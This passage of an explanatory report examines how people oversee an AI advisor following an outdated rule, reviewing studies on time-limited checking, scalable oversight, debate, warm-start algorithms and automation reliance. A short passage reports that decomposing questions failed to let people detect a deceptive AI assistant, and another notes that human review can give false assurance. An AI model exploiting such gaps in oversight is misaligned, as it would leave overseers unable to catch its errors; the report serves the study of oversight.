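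The true savings were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which may have made people more selective. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which makes their reported hours hard to interpret. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

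The later trial undermines the first as a forecast of how AI affects a developer's speed, but not the finding that people can lose time while believing they have saved it. In an office with an outdated advisor, then, a clerk's impression that the explanations help her is poor evidence that they do. The office could test this for a week by showing the extracted incomes for a random half of the refused files and timing both halves. METR's difficulties suggest doing this early, before the clerks are so used to the help that they put off the files without it.

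## When the person cannot finish the task alone

The clerk needs 12 minutes for each file, so she can finish only 40 of her 100 applications in a day, however well she knows the new limit. In other jobs, the obstacle might not be time but a document the person can't open, or a problem she couldn't solve in a month. What an outdated advisor can do for her depends on the obstacle.

| What stops the person | What an outdated advisor can supply | What she still has to do |
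|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Verdicts that are still safe under the new rule, and a provisional answer on the rest | Check as many of the rest as she can |
| No access to some of the facts | The facts, if it shows them | Apply the current rule to them |
| A problem too hard to solve, whose answer she can check | An old solution to start from | Test it and have it repaired |
| She can neither solve the problem nor check an answer | An answer of unknown quality | Nothing she does can improve it |

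### Forty checks in a day

After the limit rises to 24,000, the deadline does no harm because the clerk has just enough time to check the 40 refusals. Suppose instead that the limit falls to 14,000 and 15 of the 60 applicants whom the advisor would accept earn more than that. The 40 refusals then need no checking, but checking the 60 grants would take 720 minutes, which is more than the clerk has. She checks 40 of them at random and accepts the other 20 unread. On average, she corrects ten wrong grants and misses five.

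| After the limit falls to 14,000 | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Advisor alone | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Team, accepting the last 20 grants | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Team, leaving the last 20 undecided | 80 | 0 | 20 |

In general, write $N$ for the number of cases, $U$ for the number of verdicts that aren't safe, $e$ for the share of those that are wrong, and $k$ for the number she has time to check. If she makes no mistakes of her own, the expected number of correct decisions is

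$$N - e\,(U - k).$$

With $T$ minutes available and $s$ minutes per check, $k$ is the smaller of $T/s$ and $U$. Here $k$ is 40, so the expected number of correct grants is $100 - 0.25 \times (60 - 40) = 95$. Luck matters a little, since the 20 unread grants will contain between two and eight errors on nearly all days.

If a check takes eight minutes or less, she can check all 60 grants before the deadline. If the advisor shows the income and its page number, each check takes three minutes and all 60 take 180 minutes. An office in this position should therefore ask the advisor for this information before choosing which grants to check.

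When there isn't time to check every grant, choosing which ones to check can catch more errors than checking at random. Suppose a clerk can check only 40 of 60 grants. Thirty are for pensioners, with three errors among them, and 30 are for people in work, with 12. If she checks all the workers' grants and ten of the pensioners', she leaves about two errors, compared with about five if she picks the 40 at random. But she needs to know the two error rates to do this, and nobody knows them just after a rule change. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) addresses how to allocate a fixed number of human checks when the AI's reliability on each task is unknown. Its algorithm learns where checks are most needed as the results come in. It belongs to a family of methods that favour tasks whose error rates could still turn out to be high, so a task with few checks so far gets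 more of them.

### When to leave a file undecided

Accepting an unread verdict risks an error, while leaving the file open causes a delay. If a wrong decision costs $w$ and an undecided file costs $u$, accepting is better when

$$e\,w < u.$$

A quarter of the unread grants are wrong, so the clerk should accept them unless a wrong decision is more than four times as bad as a delay.

The harm from accepting the remaining decisions and the harm from leaving them open both depend on which way the rule moved. After the cut, accepting the last 20 grants pays 15 entitled households on time, but it also pays five that aren't entitled, some of whom may later have to repay the money. Leaving the files open makes the 15 entitled households wait. If the limit had risen instead and the clerk had gone home early with 20 refusals unread, about five of those applicants would qualify. Leaving their files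 open would spare those five a wrongful refusal that they might never appeal, and the other 15 would lose little by waiting because they will get no money either way. The error rate is 25 percent in both situations, but the case for leaving files open is much stronger for refusals than for grants.

Delay also works only if the clerk can catch up. If 100 new applications arrive every day and she leaves 20 of them open, she will have 400 open files after 20 working days, which would take ten full days to check.

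### Lawyers with seven minutes per claim

So far this report has assumed that a file is correct once a person has checked it. An experiment on contracts suggests how much depends on that assumption. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), people with degrees in administration or law who worked in legal functions read confidentiality agreements and judged whether each one supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. They had seven minutes per claim and help from a language model trained for the task.

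The experiment had five versions with 35 to 40 participants each. In all five, participants could see the model's answer and its confidence. Some versions added feedback after each decision, highlighted the words that had influenced the model, or showed similar examples from its training data. The score was F1, which falls when people apply a label wrongly and when they miss a case that should have it. In every version, participants working with the model scored at least 9.5 points out of 100 below the model alone.

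The reason is visible in two other figures. When the model was right, participants were right 76 to 87 percent of the time, so they threw away a good many correct answers. When it was wrong, they were right at most 28 percent of the time. The clerk's formula can take this into account. If she corrects a share $c$ of the wrong verdicts she checks and wrongly overturns a share $h$ of the right ones, the expected number of correct decisions becomes

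$$N - eU + k\,\big[\,e\,c - (1-e)\,h\,\big].$$

In the version with highlighted words, $c$ was about 15 percent and $h$ about 13 percent. A clerk who checked that badly would lower the office's total from 85 correct decisions to about 83. But if she caught every wrong grant, she could wrongly overturn up to a third of the right ones before her checks lowered the total.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suspect that the trouble lies in the work itself. Someone who hasn't studied the contract can't tell whether the model is right, and someone who has studied it no longer needs the model. This seems right for contracts, but it doesn't carry over to a clerk who only has to compare one income with one limit. The lawyers also had no rule that the model lacked and no notice telling them where it would fail. Nor did the main experiment include a group working without the model under the same time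 limit, so it can't show whether the model helped them at all. (In a small trial beforehand, four of five people judged a claim about a long contract correctly on their own.)

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues see more promise in sending people only the cases that the model gets wrong. The model erred on 237 of 2,091 test claims. At an average of 212 seconds each, people would need 14 hours for those, compared with 123 hours for the whole set. But the errors have to be found first, and the best AI system the researchers tried for this caught only 30 percent of them. People also did poorly on these claims, partly because the official answers were doubtful. One of the researchers re-examined 29 of them and changed the official answer on 11.

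An outdated advisor makes the sorting easier. The clerk can tell from the notice of the new limit which verdicts could be wrong, so she doesn't need a second AI to predict them. Sorting this way after the cut gives her 60 files to check, and only 15 of them need correcting, but it misses none that do.

### Fact-checkers who stopped needing help

Sorting did work in a fact-checking study that used the AI's own confidence to choose which cases went to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how well an AI and people could judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI that searched the web was right on 87.7 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for people recruited online who worked without help.

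The AI's accuracy fell to 60.5 percent on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, while a majority vote of several people reached 71.3 percent. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, higher than either achieved alone.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was clearly better than no help. It raised individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Displays that combined the AI's reasoning with its verdict helped even more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong, so they produced no net gain. In a larger follow-up, people who saw the evidence handled the difficult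 sentences and the AI handled the rest, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

The benefit didn't last into a later round with the same pool of people, when unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The evidence then made no significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate than they were without help. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice. Weaker participants dropping out might explain some of it, but that would still mean that people who can do the task get less from the help. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI was still worthwhile, reaching 90.3 percent accuracy.

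*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 of them. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46 questions. On the other 76, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. The shortlist thus helped people recognise a correct answer, but there is no good evidence that it helped them reject a wrong one.

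Neither result shows that an advisor's confidence would help the clerk choose the right files to check. Both models were less confident where they were more often wrong, but an advisor with an old limit has no such reason to be less confident about an income of 22,000. The confidence measures that Elbadry and colleagues tested on changed facts were barely better than guessing. Practice would also help the clerk in a different way from the fact-checkers. She already knows how to judge a file, so she would gain speed, and if she got down to eight minutes a check, she could examine all 60 grants.

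### When the advisor has read something the person hasn't

A lack of time can be hard to tell from a lack of access, because someone with five minutes can't read a document that takes half an hour. But more time wouldn't help the clerk if the incomes were in a tax database that only the advisor may search. If the advisor gives her the income itself, her decision is as reliable as the advisor's reading of it. If it gives her only verdicts, she can't resolve any refusal made after the limit rises until someone with access looks up the income.

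*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that covers both situations. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge that the participants didn't have and weren't allowed to look up. The others came from QuALITY and were about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

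| Percentage of correct answers | Exam questions | Long stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with assistant, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both sets, the pairs did much better than either the person or the assistant alone. The lawyers did worse than their model, although they had two minutes more per claim than the story readers had per question. One difference is that Bowman's participants could question the assistant. For the stories, they asked for a quotation containing the answer and then searched the text for it, which took seconds. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a name or an object they could search for. They came to trust it more on facts than on interpretation.

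On the exam questions they had no text to search, so they checked whether the assistant's answers were consistent. They asked for definitions and single facts before revealing what they wanted to know, or asked about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation between questions. They learned to trust the facts it gave and to distrust long chains of reasoning. Someone with an outdated advisor has good reason to do the same, but consistency would be a poor test of the advisor, because one that always applies an old limit will give the same wrong answer however often she restarts the conversation.

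Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. When the four-person vote gave the highest possible confidence, 19 percent of the answers were wrong on the exam questions and 12 percent on the stories.

The design also favours the pairs somewhat. Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five participants on each task, because that person scored far above the others without help and above the assistant. They wanted to study people who need help, so the result holds only for such people. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. With only four people per task, individual talent could account for some of the gain.

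A related idea is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, such debates help mainly when the debaters know facts that the judge doesn't. A debate could therefore help the clerk when she has no access to the tax database, but it would add little if she had the file open and knew the limit.

### Starting from an outdated solution

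A person could not solve some problems even with unlimited time and every document. Suppose the office wants to assign 500 inspectors to 500 districts, one each, so that total travel time is as short as possible. Nobody can work this out by hand. The office has last year's assignment, but several roads have changed since.

Computer scientists have studied how much an old or uncertain answer can speed up the search for a new one. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field, which covers methods that use fallible predictions but still have mathematical guarantees. Such a method should run faster than the standard one when the prediction is good (consistency) and no slower when it is bad (robustness). It should also slow down gradually as the prediction gets worse.

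*Faster Matchings via Learned Duals* (Dinitz, Im and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of this kind for exactly the inspectors' problem. It reuses a set of *prices*, one number for each inspector and each district, rather than the old assignment itself. The two prices of a pair may never add up to more than that pair's travel time. Every full assignment uses each inspector and each district once, so its total travel time can't be less than the sum of all the prices. If an assignment's total equals that sum, no other assignment can be faster, so anyone with the prices can confirm that it is the best possible with simple addition.

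A version with two inspectors and two districts shows the steps.

| Pair | Minutes last year | Minutes now |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, north | 30 | 55 |
| Ann, south | 50 | 50 |
| Ben, north | 40 | 30 |
| Ben, south | 40 | 40 |

Last year Ann went north and Ben south, for a total of 70 minutes. Prices of 30 for Ann, 40 for Ben and zero for both districts prove that this was the best assignment. Starting from those prices, the method finds the new one as follows:

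1. It compares the old prices with the current times. Ben's price and the northern district's add up to 40, but that journey now takes 30 minutes, so the prices break the rule.
2. It repairs them by lowering Ben's price to 30. In a larger problem it moves from one inspector or district to the next, each time lowering a price by the largest excess it finds there.
3. It looks for pairs whose prices add up exactly to their travel time, and assigns as many people as it can using only those pairs. Here only Ben and the northern district fit, so Ann has nowhere to go.
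4. It raises Ann's price until another pair fits. At 50, Ann and the southern district do. (If a group of inspectors is competing for too few districts, it raises the inspectors' prices and lowers those of the districts by the same amount.)
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until everyone has a district. Ann now goes south and Ben north, for a total of 80 minutes, which equals the sum of the prices.

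This took one round of raising prices. Starting with every price at zero would have taken two.

The running time depends on how wrong the old prices are. Write $\hat{y}$ for the old prices, $y^*$ for the best current ones, and $\eta = \sum_i |\hat{y}_i - y^*_i|$ for the total error. The repair is quick, and at worst it triples the error. If all times are whole numbers, each later round raises the sum of the prices by at least one, so the number of rounds can't exceed the error that remains. For $n$ inspectors and districts in total and $m$ possible pairs, the time grows roughly in proportion to

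$$m\sqrt{n}\,\cdot \min(\eta, \sqrt{n}).$$

The standard technique, the Hungarian method, takes time proportional to $mn$. The old prices are therefore guaranteed to save time only if $\eta$ is below $\sqrt{n}$. With 500 inspectors and 500 districts, the total error across the 1,000 prices must be less than about 32 minutes, which is hard to achieve.

In practice the method did better than this suggests. Dinitz and colleagues took the median of the best prices from 20 earlier problems and used it as the starting point for new problems. On four of five real data sets, this cut the number of rounds by more than half. On artificial problems with so much random variation that the earlier ones carried almost no information, the method did about as well as the standard one.

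They say their approach suits problems where the input may change a great deal but the best solution stays much the same. We can think about changed rules the same way. Last year's solution is still valuable after a 40-page amendment that barely changes the best assignment, but a single new sentence can make it worthless if it changes that assignment enough.

### Limiting the loss from a bad start

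The $\sqrt{n}$ in the formula is a safeguard against bad prices. With suitable choices in the third and fourth steps, the method turns into the Hungarian method when the prices are bad, so the worst case is no worse than starting from nothing. *Discrete-Convex-Analysis-Based Framework for Warm-Starting Algorithms with Predictions* (Sakaue and Oki, 2022) extends the approach to other problems, including one in image processing. Its bound depends on the largest error in any single price instead of the sum of all the errors, so it can be far lower. But the bound has no general ceiling, so Sakaue and Oki suggest running a standard algorithm alongside. Alternating between the two methods takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one alone.

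A person can protect herself in the same way by setting a time limit. If a job takes an hour from scratch and she gives the old solution ten minutes before abandoning it, she loses at most ten minutes when the solution is useless.

An office that solves a similar problem every day also has to choose which old solution to start from. *Competitive strategies to use "warm start" algorithms with predictions* (Srinivas and Blum, 2024) shows that yesterday's solution is a good default. The proof compares it with an ideal guide, a starting point that can move each day to follow the solutions. The guide's total is its distance from each day's solution plus the distance it moves between days. The distance from yesterday's solution to today's is at most the distance from yesterday's solution to the guide, plus the guide's move overnight, plus its distance from today's solution. Added up over many days,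 this counts the guide's distance from each solution at most twice and each move once, so the total distance when always starting from yesterday's solution is at most about twice the guide's total.

This reasoning fails if the solutions jump between several patterns, for example if winter and summer have different rules. On the first day of winter, last winter's solution is then a better starting point than yesterday's. Srinivas and Blum therefore search from all earlier solutions at once, giving more effort to recent ones and dropping any whose search area another has already covered. The guarantee gets much weaker as the number of patterns grows, but the method doesn't require that number in advance. This is a reason to keep old versions of an outdated advisor, since a government may reverse a rule it has only just changed.

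### Why repairing a plan can be as hard as making one

Repair works well for the inspectors because the prices show how far away the answer is, and every round brings them closer to it. Many problems have no such measure. In *planning*, for example, a program must find a series of actions, each with its own conditions and effects, that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) proves that starting from an old plan is not guaranteed to reduce the work, even if the new goal differs from the old one in only one condition.

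The proof starts by supposing that a method could always adapt a plan quickly when one condition is added to the goal. Anyone could then solve any planning problem quickly by starting with an empty plan for an empty goal and adding the conditions one at a time. So no such method can exist unless planning in general is easier than computer scientists believe.

Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can be harder than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler describe a class of problems for which a computer can quickly find a new plan, but finding the one that preserves the most old steps is as hard as some of the most difficult problems in computer science, because the computer must work out which steps to keep. They conclude that keeping old steps makes sense when changing them would itself cause problems, for instance because people have already started to carry them out, but not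 as a way of saving time.

These results cover the worst case, so they don't rule out savings on ordinary problems. Nebel and Koehler also tested two programs that reuse plans. One had to stack eight blocks into a tower, starting from plans for towers of other sizes. When the old and new problems were alike, reuse took no longer than planning from scratch. When the starting arrangements differed more, it sometimes took over five times as long. The other program saved time on email tasks but lost time on every block task. Much of the loss came from matching old blocks to new ones, which is harder when all the blocks are alike than when some objects are messages and others are mailboxes. The tests were small and left out shortcuts that would have made the first program faster on blocks.

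Repair did better in newer experiments. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) cites tests on travel itineraries in which repair kept 86 to 92 percent of the original content, compared with 57 to 65 percent for planning anew. Repair also succeeded at least as often, except when the strongest model had to plan around several disruptions at once. Among rule changes, the nearest equivalent to several simultaneous disruptions is probably the replacement of a whole rule, after which little of the old solution may be worth saving.

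In all these studies, software repaired the old solution and could test every step against the current problem. A person repairing an old answer by hand may be slower to notice that it cannot be fixed.

### When she can neither solve nor check

Suppose the benefit no longer depends on income but on whether an illness prevents regular work. The advisor still recommends refusals based on income. The clerk knows the new rule, but she can't interpret a medical report, so she can't decide the case or tell whether a verdict is right. Even with her signature, the team's decisions are only as accurate as the advisor's. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about how organisations put AI agents to work, notes that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking. The office would be safer with an openly automatic decision, because nobody would believe that a person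 had examined it.

Dividing a hard question into parts that people can judge sometimes helps, but the parts may not answer the original question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes an experiment in which this method worked for facts and reading comprehension but failed completely for detecting deception. From the parts, people could learn what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

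People who can't find the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist might not know what a patient has but still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial judgements. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and experts have ruled out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. When the AI is wrong, it will pick the ruled-out answer about a third of the time. So if it picks the ruled-out answer on 5 percent of the questions, it is wrong on about 15 percent.

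An office could use such an estimate to decide whether to keep the advisor. The clerk still wouldn't know which 15 of her 100 files are wrong, and she needs a doctor for those.

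## Whether people who know better resist outdated advice

So far the clerk has always used what she knows. When the advisor refuses someone who earns 22,000, she remembers that the limit is now 24,000 and overturns the refusal. Real people may not always do this. They can accept a verdict that breaks a rule they know, which is overreliance, or lose faith in the advisor and reject verdicts that are still correct, which researchers call *disuse*.

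No experiment seems to have tested this directly by teaching people a new rule, giving them an AI that still follows the old one, and counting both kinds of error. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on how people come to understand an AI's behaviour, notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error. Existing experiments differ from the clerk's office mainly in how much people knew beforehand about where the AI would fail.

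### A threshold at about 70 percent

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 data points from 20 studies of people who worked with imperfect diagnostic aids, such as alarms that warn of a fault. The benefit of an aid shrank as its reliability fell, and below about 70 percent reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) point out that people may keep depending on an aid when they would do better to ignore it. This could explain why people did worse even though they were free to ignore the aid. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold slightly higher, at around 75 percent.

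An earlier experiment shows how a poor aid can do harm. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone. They had to find and report on targets, search the ground for small camouflaged objects, and watch gauges for system failures, of which there were ten. One group watched the gauges without help, and another had an alarm that sounded at every failure. Two more groups had alarms that were 60 percent reliable. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. Pilots with an alarm knew whether it was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of error it made more often.

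| Alarm | Failures detected when not busy | Response time | Failures detected when busy | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.2 s | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 2.2 s | 100% | 4.8 s |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 100% | 3.0 s | 42% | 23.3 s |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 100% | 3.4 s | 58% | 14.8 s |

When the pilots had little else to do, even a poor alarm cut their response time from about seven seconds to three. But when they were inspecting something on the ground, those with a poor alarm detected far fewer failures than those with no alarm. The alarm that mostly gave false alarms missed only one failure in ten, so its users must have ignored or put off responding to many true warnings. Eye-tracking showed that, when busy, they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, while the other two groups with alarms took about four. They then seem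 to have spent several more seconds checking whether the failure was real.

The groups had only about ten pilots each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. False alarms don't always do this much damage. Wickens and Colcombe tested a cockpit alert for nearby aircraft that was about 75 percent reliable. When they shifted its errors from an even mix of false alarms and misses to four false alarms for every miss, pilots followed the alerts less readily but judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task that simulated flying.

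### Errors a person can foresee

The clerk's advisor is 90 percent accurate, well above the 70 percent threshold, but a larger change in the rules could take it below. Suppose the income limit rises to 50,000 and all 40 applicants the advisor refuses earn less than that. The advisor is then correct on 60 of 100 applications, no better than the poor drone alarms, so the office should switch it off under the 70 percent rule. But its 60 grants are all correct, and a clerk who can see the income beside each refusal can check and reverse all 40 refusals in two hours.

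The rule fails here because it uses the aid's overall reliability. The pilots couldn't predict individual errors, so they could only adjust how much they trusted the alarm overall. A clerk who knows where the errors are can accept one verdict and check another, so the relevant reliability is that of the verdicts she accepts unchecked.

This only works if she can recognise a changed case. If the advisor gives only verdicts, she knows that every error is a refusal but not which refusals are wrong. The pilots whose alarm gave mostly false alarms knew about as much. She also needs to know the income to tell which refusals are wrong. Something like the 70 percent threshold may therefore still apply to an outdated advisor that gives only verdicts, at least for the verdicts that the change has made unreliable.

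### Finding the weak spot by trial and error

A *mental model* is a person's idea of how a system behaves, including when it fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people form one. Participants worked on a simulated assembly line, where an AI called Marvin judged whether each passing object was defective. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The rule for defects was random, so participants couldn't learn to spot them and could earn money only by working out when Marvin failed.

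In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and began to avoid small circles reliably only after about 45 objects. People earned more when all of Marvin's errors fit one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they fit two, such as red squares and small circles. People tended to earn less when the objects had more features.

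The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. If Marvin erred on only one kind of object, people gradually learned to avoid its mistakes, even when it got some of those objects right. In another version, it misjudged 85 percent of that kind and 15 percent of everything else. People hardly improved in that version and chose the better action only about half the time. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers sometimes accept a slightly less accurate AI if its errors are easier to predict.

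The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80 percent of the time. Outside its weak spot, accepting an answer earned 4 cents when Marvin was always right, but an average of only 1 cent when it was right 85 percent of the time. In the second case, someone who gave up and pressed the button every time lost very little.

A moved limit produces errors of the easiest kind, because income alone describes them. A language model that has mixed up parts of several rules is more like the version of Marvin that people failed to learn. Unlike Marvin's users, the clerk can also read about the weak spot in a notice. (An update to the advisor can make such a mental model wrong again, as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) warns.)

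People who understand an AI's weakness can sometimes prevent the failure as well as override it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game with AIs designed to fail in certain situations. One stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this could use their own units to draw the enemy out of that quarter so that the AI kept fighting. Players who understood the AI better did better overall, although they may simply have been better players.

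### Telling people where the AI fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told some participants where a simulated AI was weak. The tasks involved fake hotel reviews and birds, the two experiments Vaccaro and colleagues used as an illustration, and satellite images. Each of 225 participants judged 30 items, either alone, with the AI's answers, or with the same answers plus a short warning on ten of the items. A warning might say that the AI was 20 percent accurate on that type of item. On the other 20 items, the AI was right 95 percent of the time.

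The warnings helped most with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, so they must have followed wrong answers that they could have corrected. With the warning, that loss disappeared. This is the closest evidence here to the clerk's situation, because people could tell the woodpeckers apart themselves and knew that the AI often couldn't. But they saw the warning each time, whereas the clerk has to remember the notice.

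The warnings on hotel reviews had no detectable effect on the reviews that carried them. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override the AI, even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review could only be genuine or fake, so anyone who read that the AI was 20 percent accurate on a certain type of review could have been right about 80 percent of the time by always reversing its answer. There is no sign that people did this. This is discouraging for the idea that a clerk can work back from an outdated verdict to the facts, since reversing an answer is about the simplest reasoning of that kind.

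Adding warnings to the AI's answers did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. In two tasks, people who saw the warnings did significantly better than people who had no AI, but people who saw only the AI's answers did not. The evidence for warnings therefore depends heavily on the woodpecker results.

*Onboarding* teaches people about an AI's weak spots before they start working with it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that prepares onboarding lessons automatically. The program searches records of people working with an AI for groups of similar cases on which they trusted it too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in words, for example as driving on a clear highway at night. In each lesson, the user tries one case, learns whether she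 and the AI were right, and reads a rule about when to trust the AI on similar cases. At the end, she repeats any lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. One was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, and the other was to answer exam questions.

| Percentage of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
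| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, advice on screen about when to trust it | 81.4 | 69.8 |

On traffic light images, people who had taken the lessons were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't, and they took about six seconds per image instead of eight. A shorter course of examples and feedback, without stated rules, produced no clear improvement. But Mozannar and colleagues chose that course's examples by a different method, so the rules may not explain the difference. On exam questions, the lessons had no effect on accuracy, probably because someone who can answer only half of the questions gains little from knowing that the AI is weak in a subject. Showing advice on the screen without lessons seemed to make people slightly less accurate on these questions,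 and slowed them down by about six seconds per question.

In both sets of experiments, knowing where the AI failed helped mainly when people could work out the right answer themselves. The clerk can do this as long as she has the income figure.

People also need the right kind of knowledge about an AI. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical phrases. Those who read a description of how the system was built understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The clerk might benefit more from a card on her desk with the numbers 20,000 and 24,000 than from an afternoon course on how language models work.

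### Call workers and nurses

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that call workers at a child-welfare office resisted a faulty computer tool. The workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate, and the tool showed them a risk score for each report. Some scores were wrong because the tool had miscalculated families' past contact with child welfare services. When the score was too low, the workers were more likely to have the case investigated, so they often caught families whose risk the tool had understated.

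Later decisions are some evidence that the call workers' overrides were sensible. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations. Across the office, the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63 to 56 percent after the tool was introduced. A social worker's decision doesn't prove that the call worker was right, since both may have relied on the same information.

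According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, it was important that the call workers were free to depart from the score and could look up the correct records. Their tool had some of the facts wrong, whereas the clerk's outdated advisor has the facts right but the rule wrong. In both cases the person can check the output against a reliable source, which is the records for the call workers and the current rule for the clerk.

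Nurses did much worse in a more recent experiment, which the researchers who ran it describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. In some versions, participants saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. The researchers scored participants on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

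Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with its most misleading ones. A loss of 100 percent means they no longer distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies at all, and a larger loss means they were more worried about the patients who were not emergencies. Nurses had found these same misleading cases easy without AI. Participants therefore knew enough to judge the patients correctly on their own, but the wrong predictions still changed their minds. The researchers found no sign that participants had made less effort or had knowingly left the decision to the AI.

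Most of these participants were students, which may explain part of the difference from the call workers, although the researchers say that years of experience don't reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes. The kind of knowledge probably matters more. A nurse combines many signs into an overall impression, and a number an AI presents confidently can shift that impression without her noticing. A call worker who has looked up a family's record has a fact that contradicts the score. The clerk's new limit is more like the record, because the clerk can see that 22,000 is below 24,000 whatever the AI predicts. This is only a plausible reading of two very different studies, and nobody seems to have varied the kind of knowledge in a single experiment.

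### Whether written reasons make it worse

Language models can explain their verdicts fluently, which might make a wrong verdict harder to resist. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, with 228 people who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. Participants worked alone, with an AI's recommendations, or with recommendations and written reasons. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024), reports that 72 of them were experts and 156 were community screeners.

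People who received AI recommendations, with or without written reasons, made better decisions than people working alone. The written reasons led people to follow the AI more often, but Lane and colleagues found no improvement in their decisions compared with bare recommendations. The extra advice people followed must therefore have included enough bad advice to cancel out the good. The reasons also appeared to lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

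Expertise gave little protection. In another report on the experiment, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) found that the reasons influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise. They see less need for human oversight on objective criteria, where AI can make decisions more uniform. An outdated rule complicates that advice, because an income limit is an objective criterion and the advisor would consistently apply the old one to everybody.

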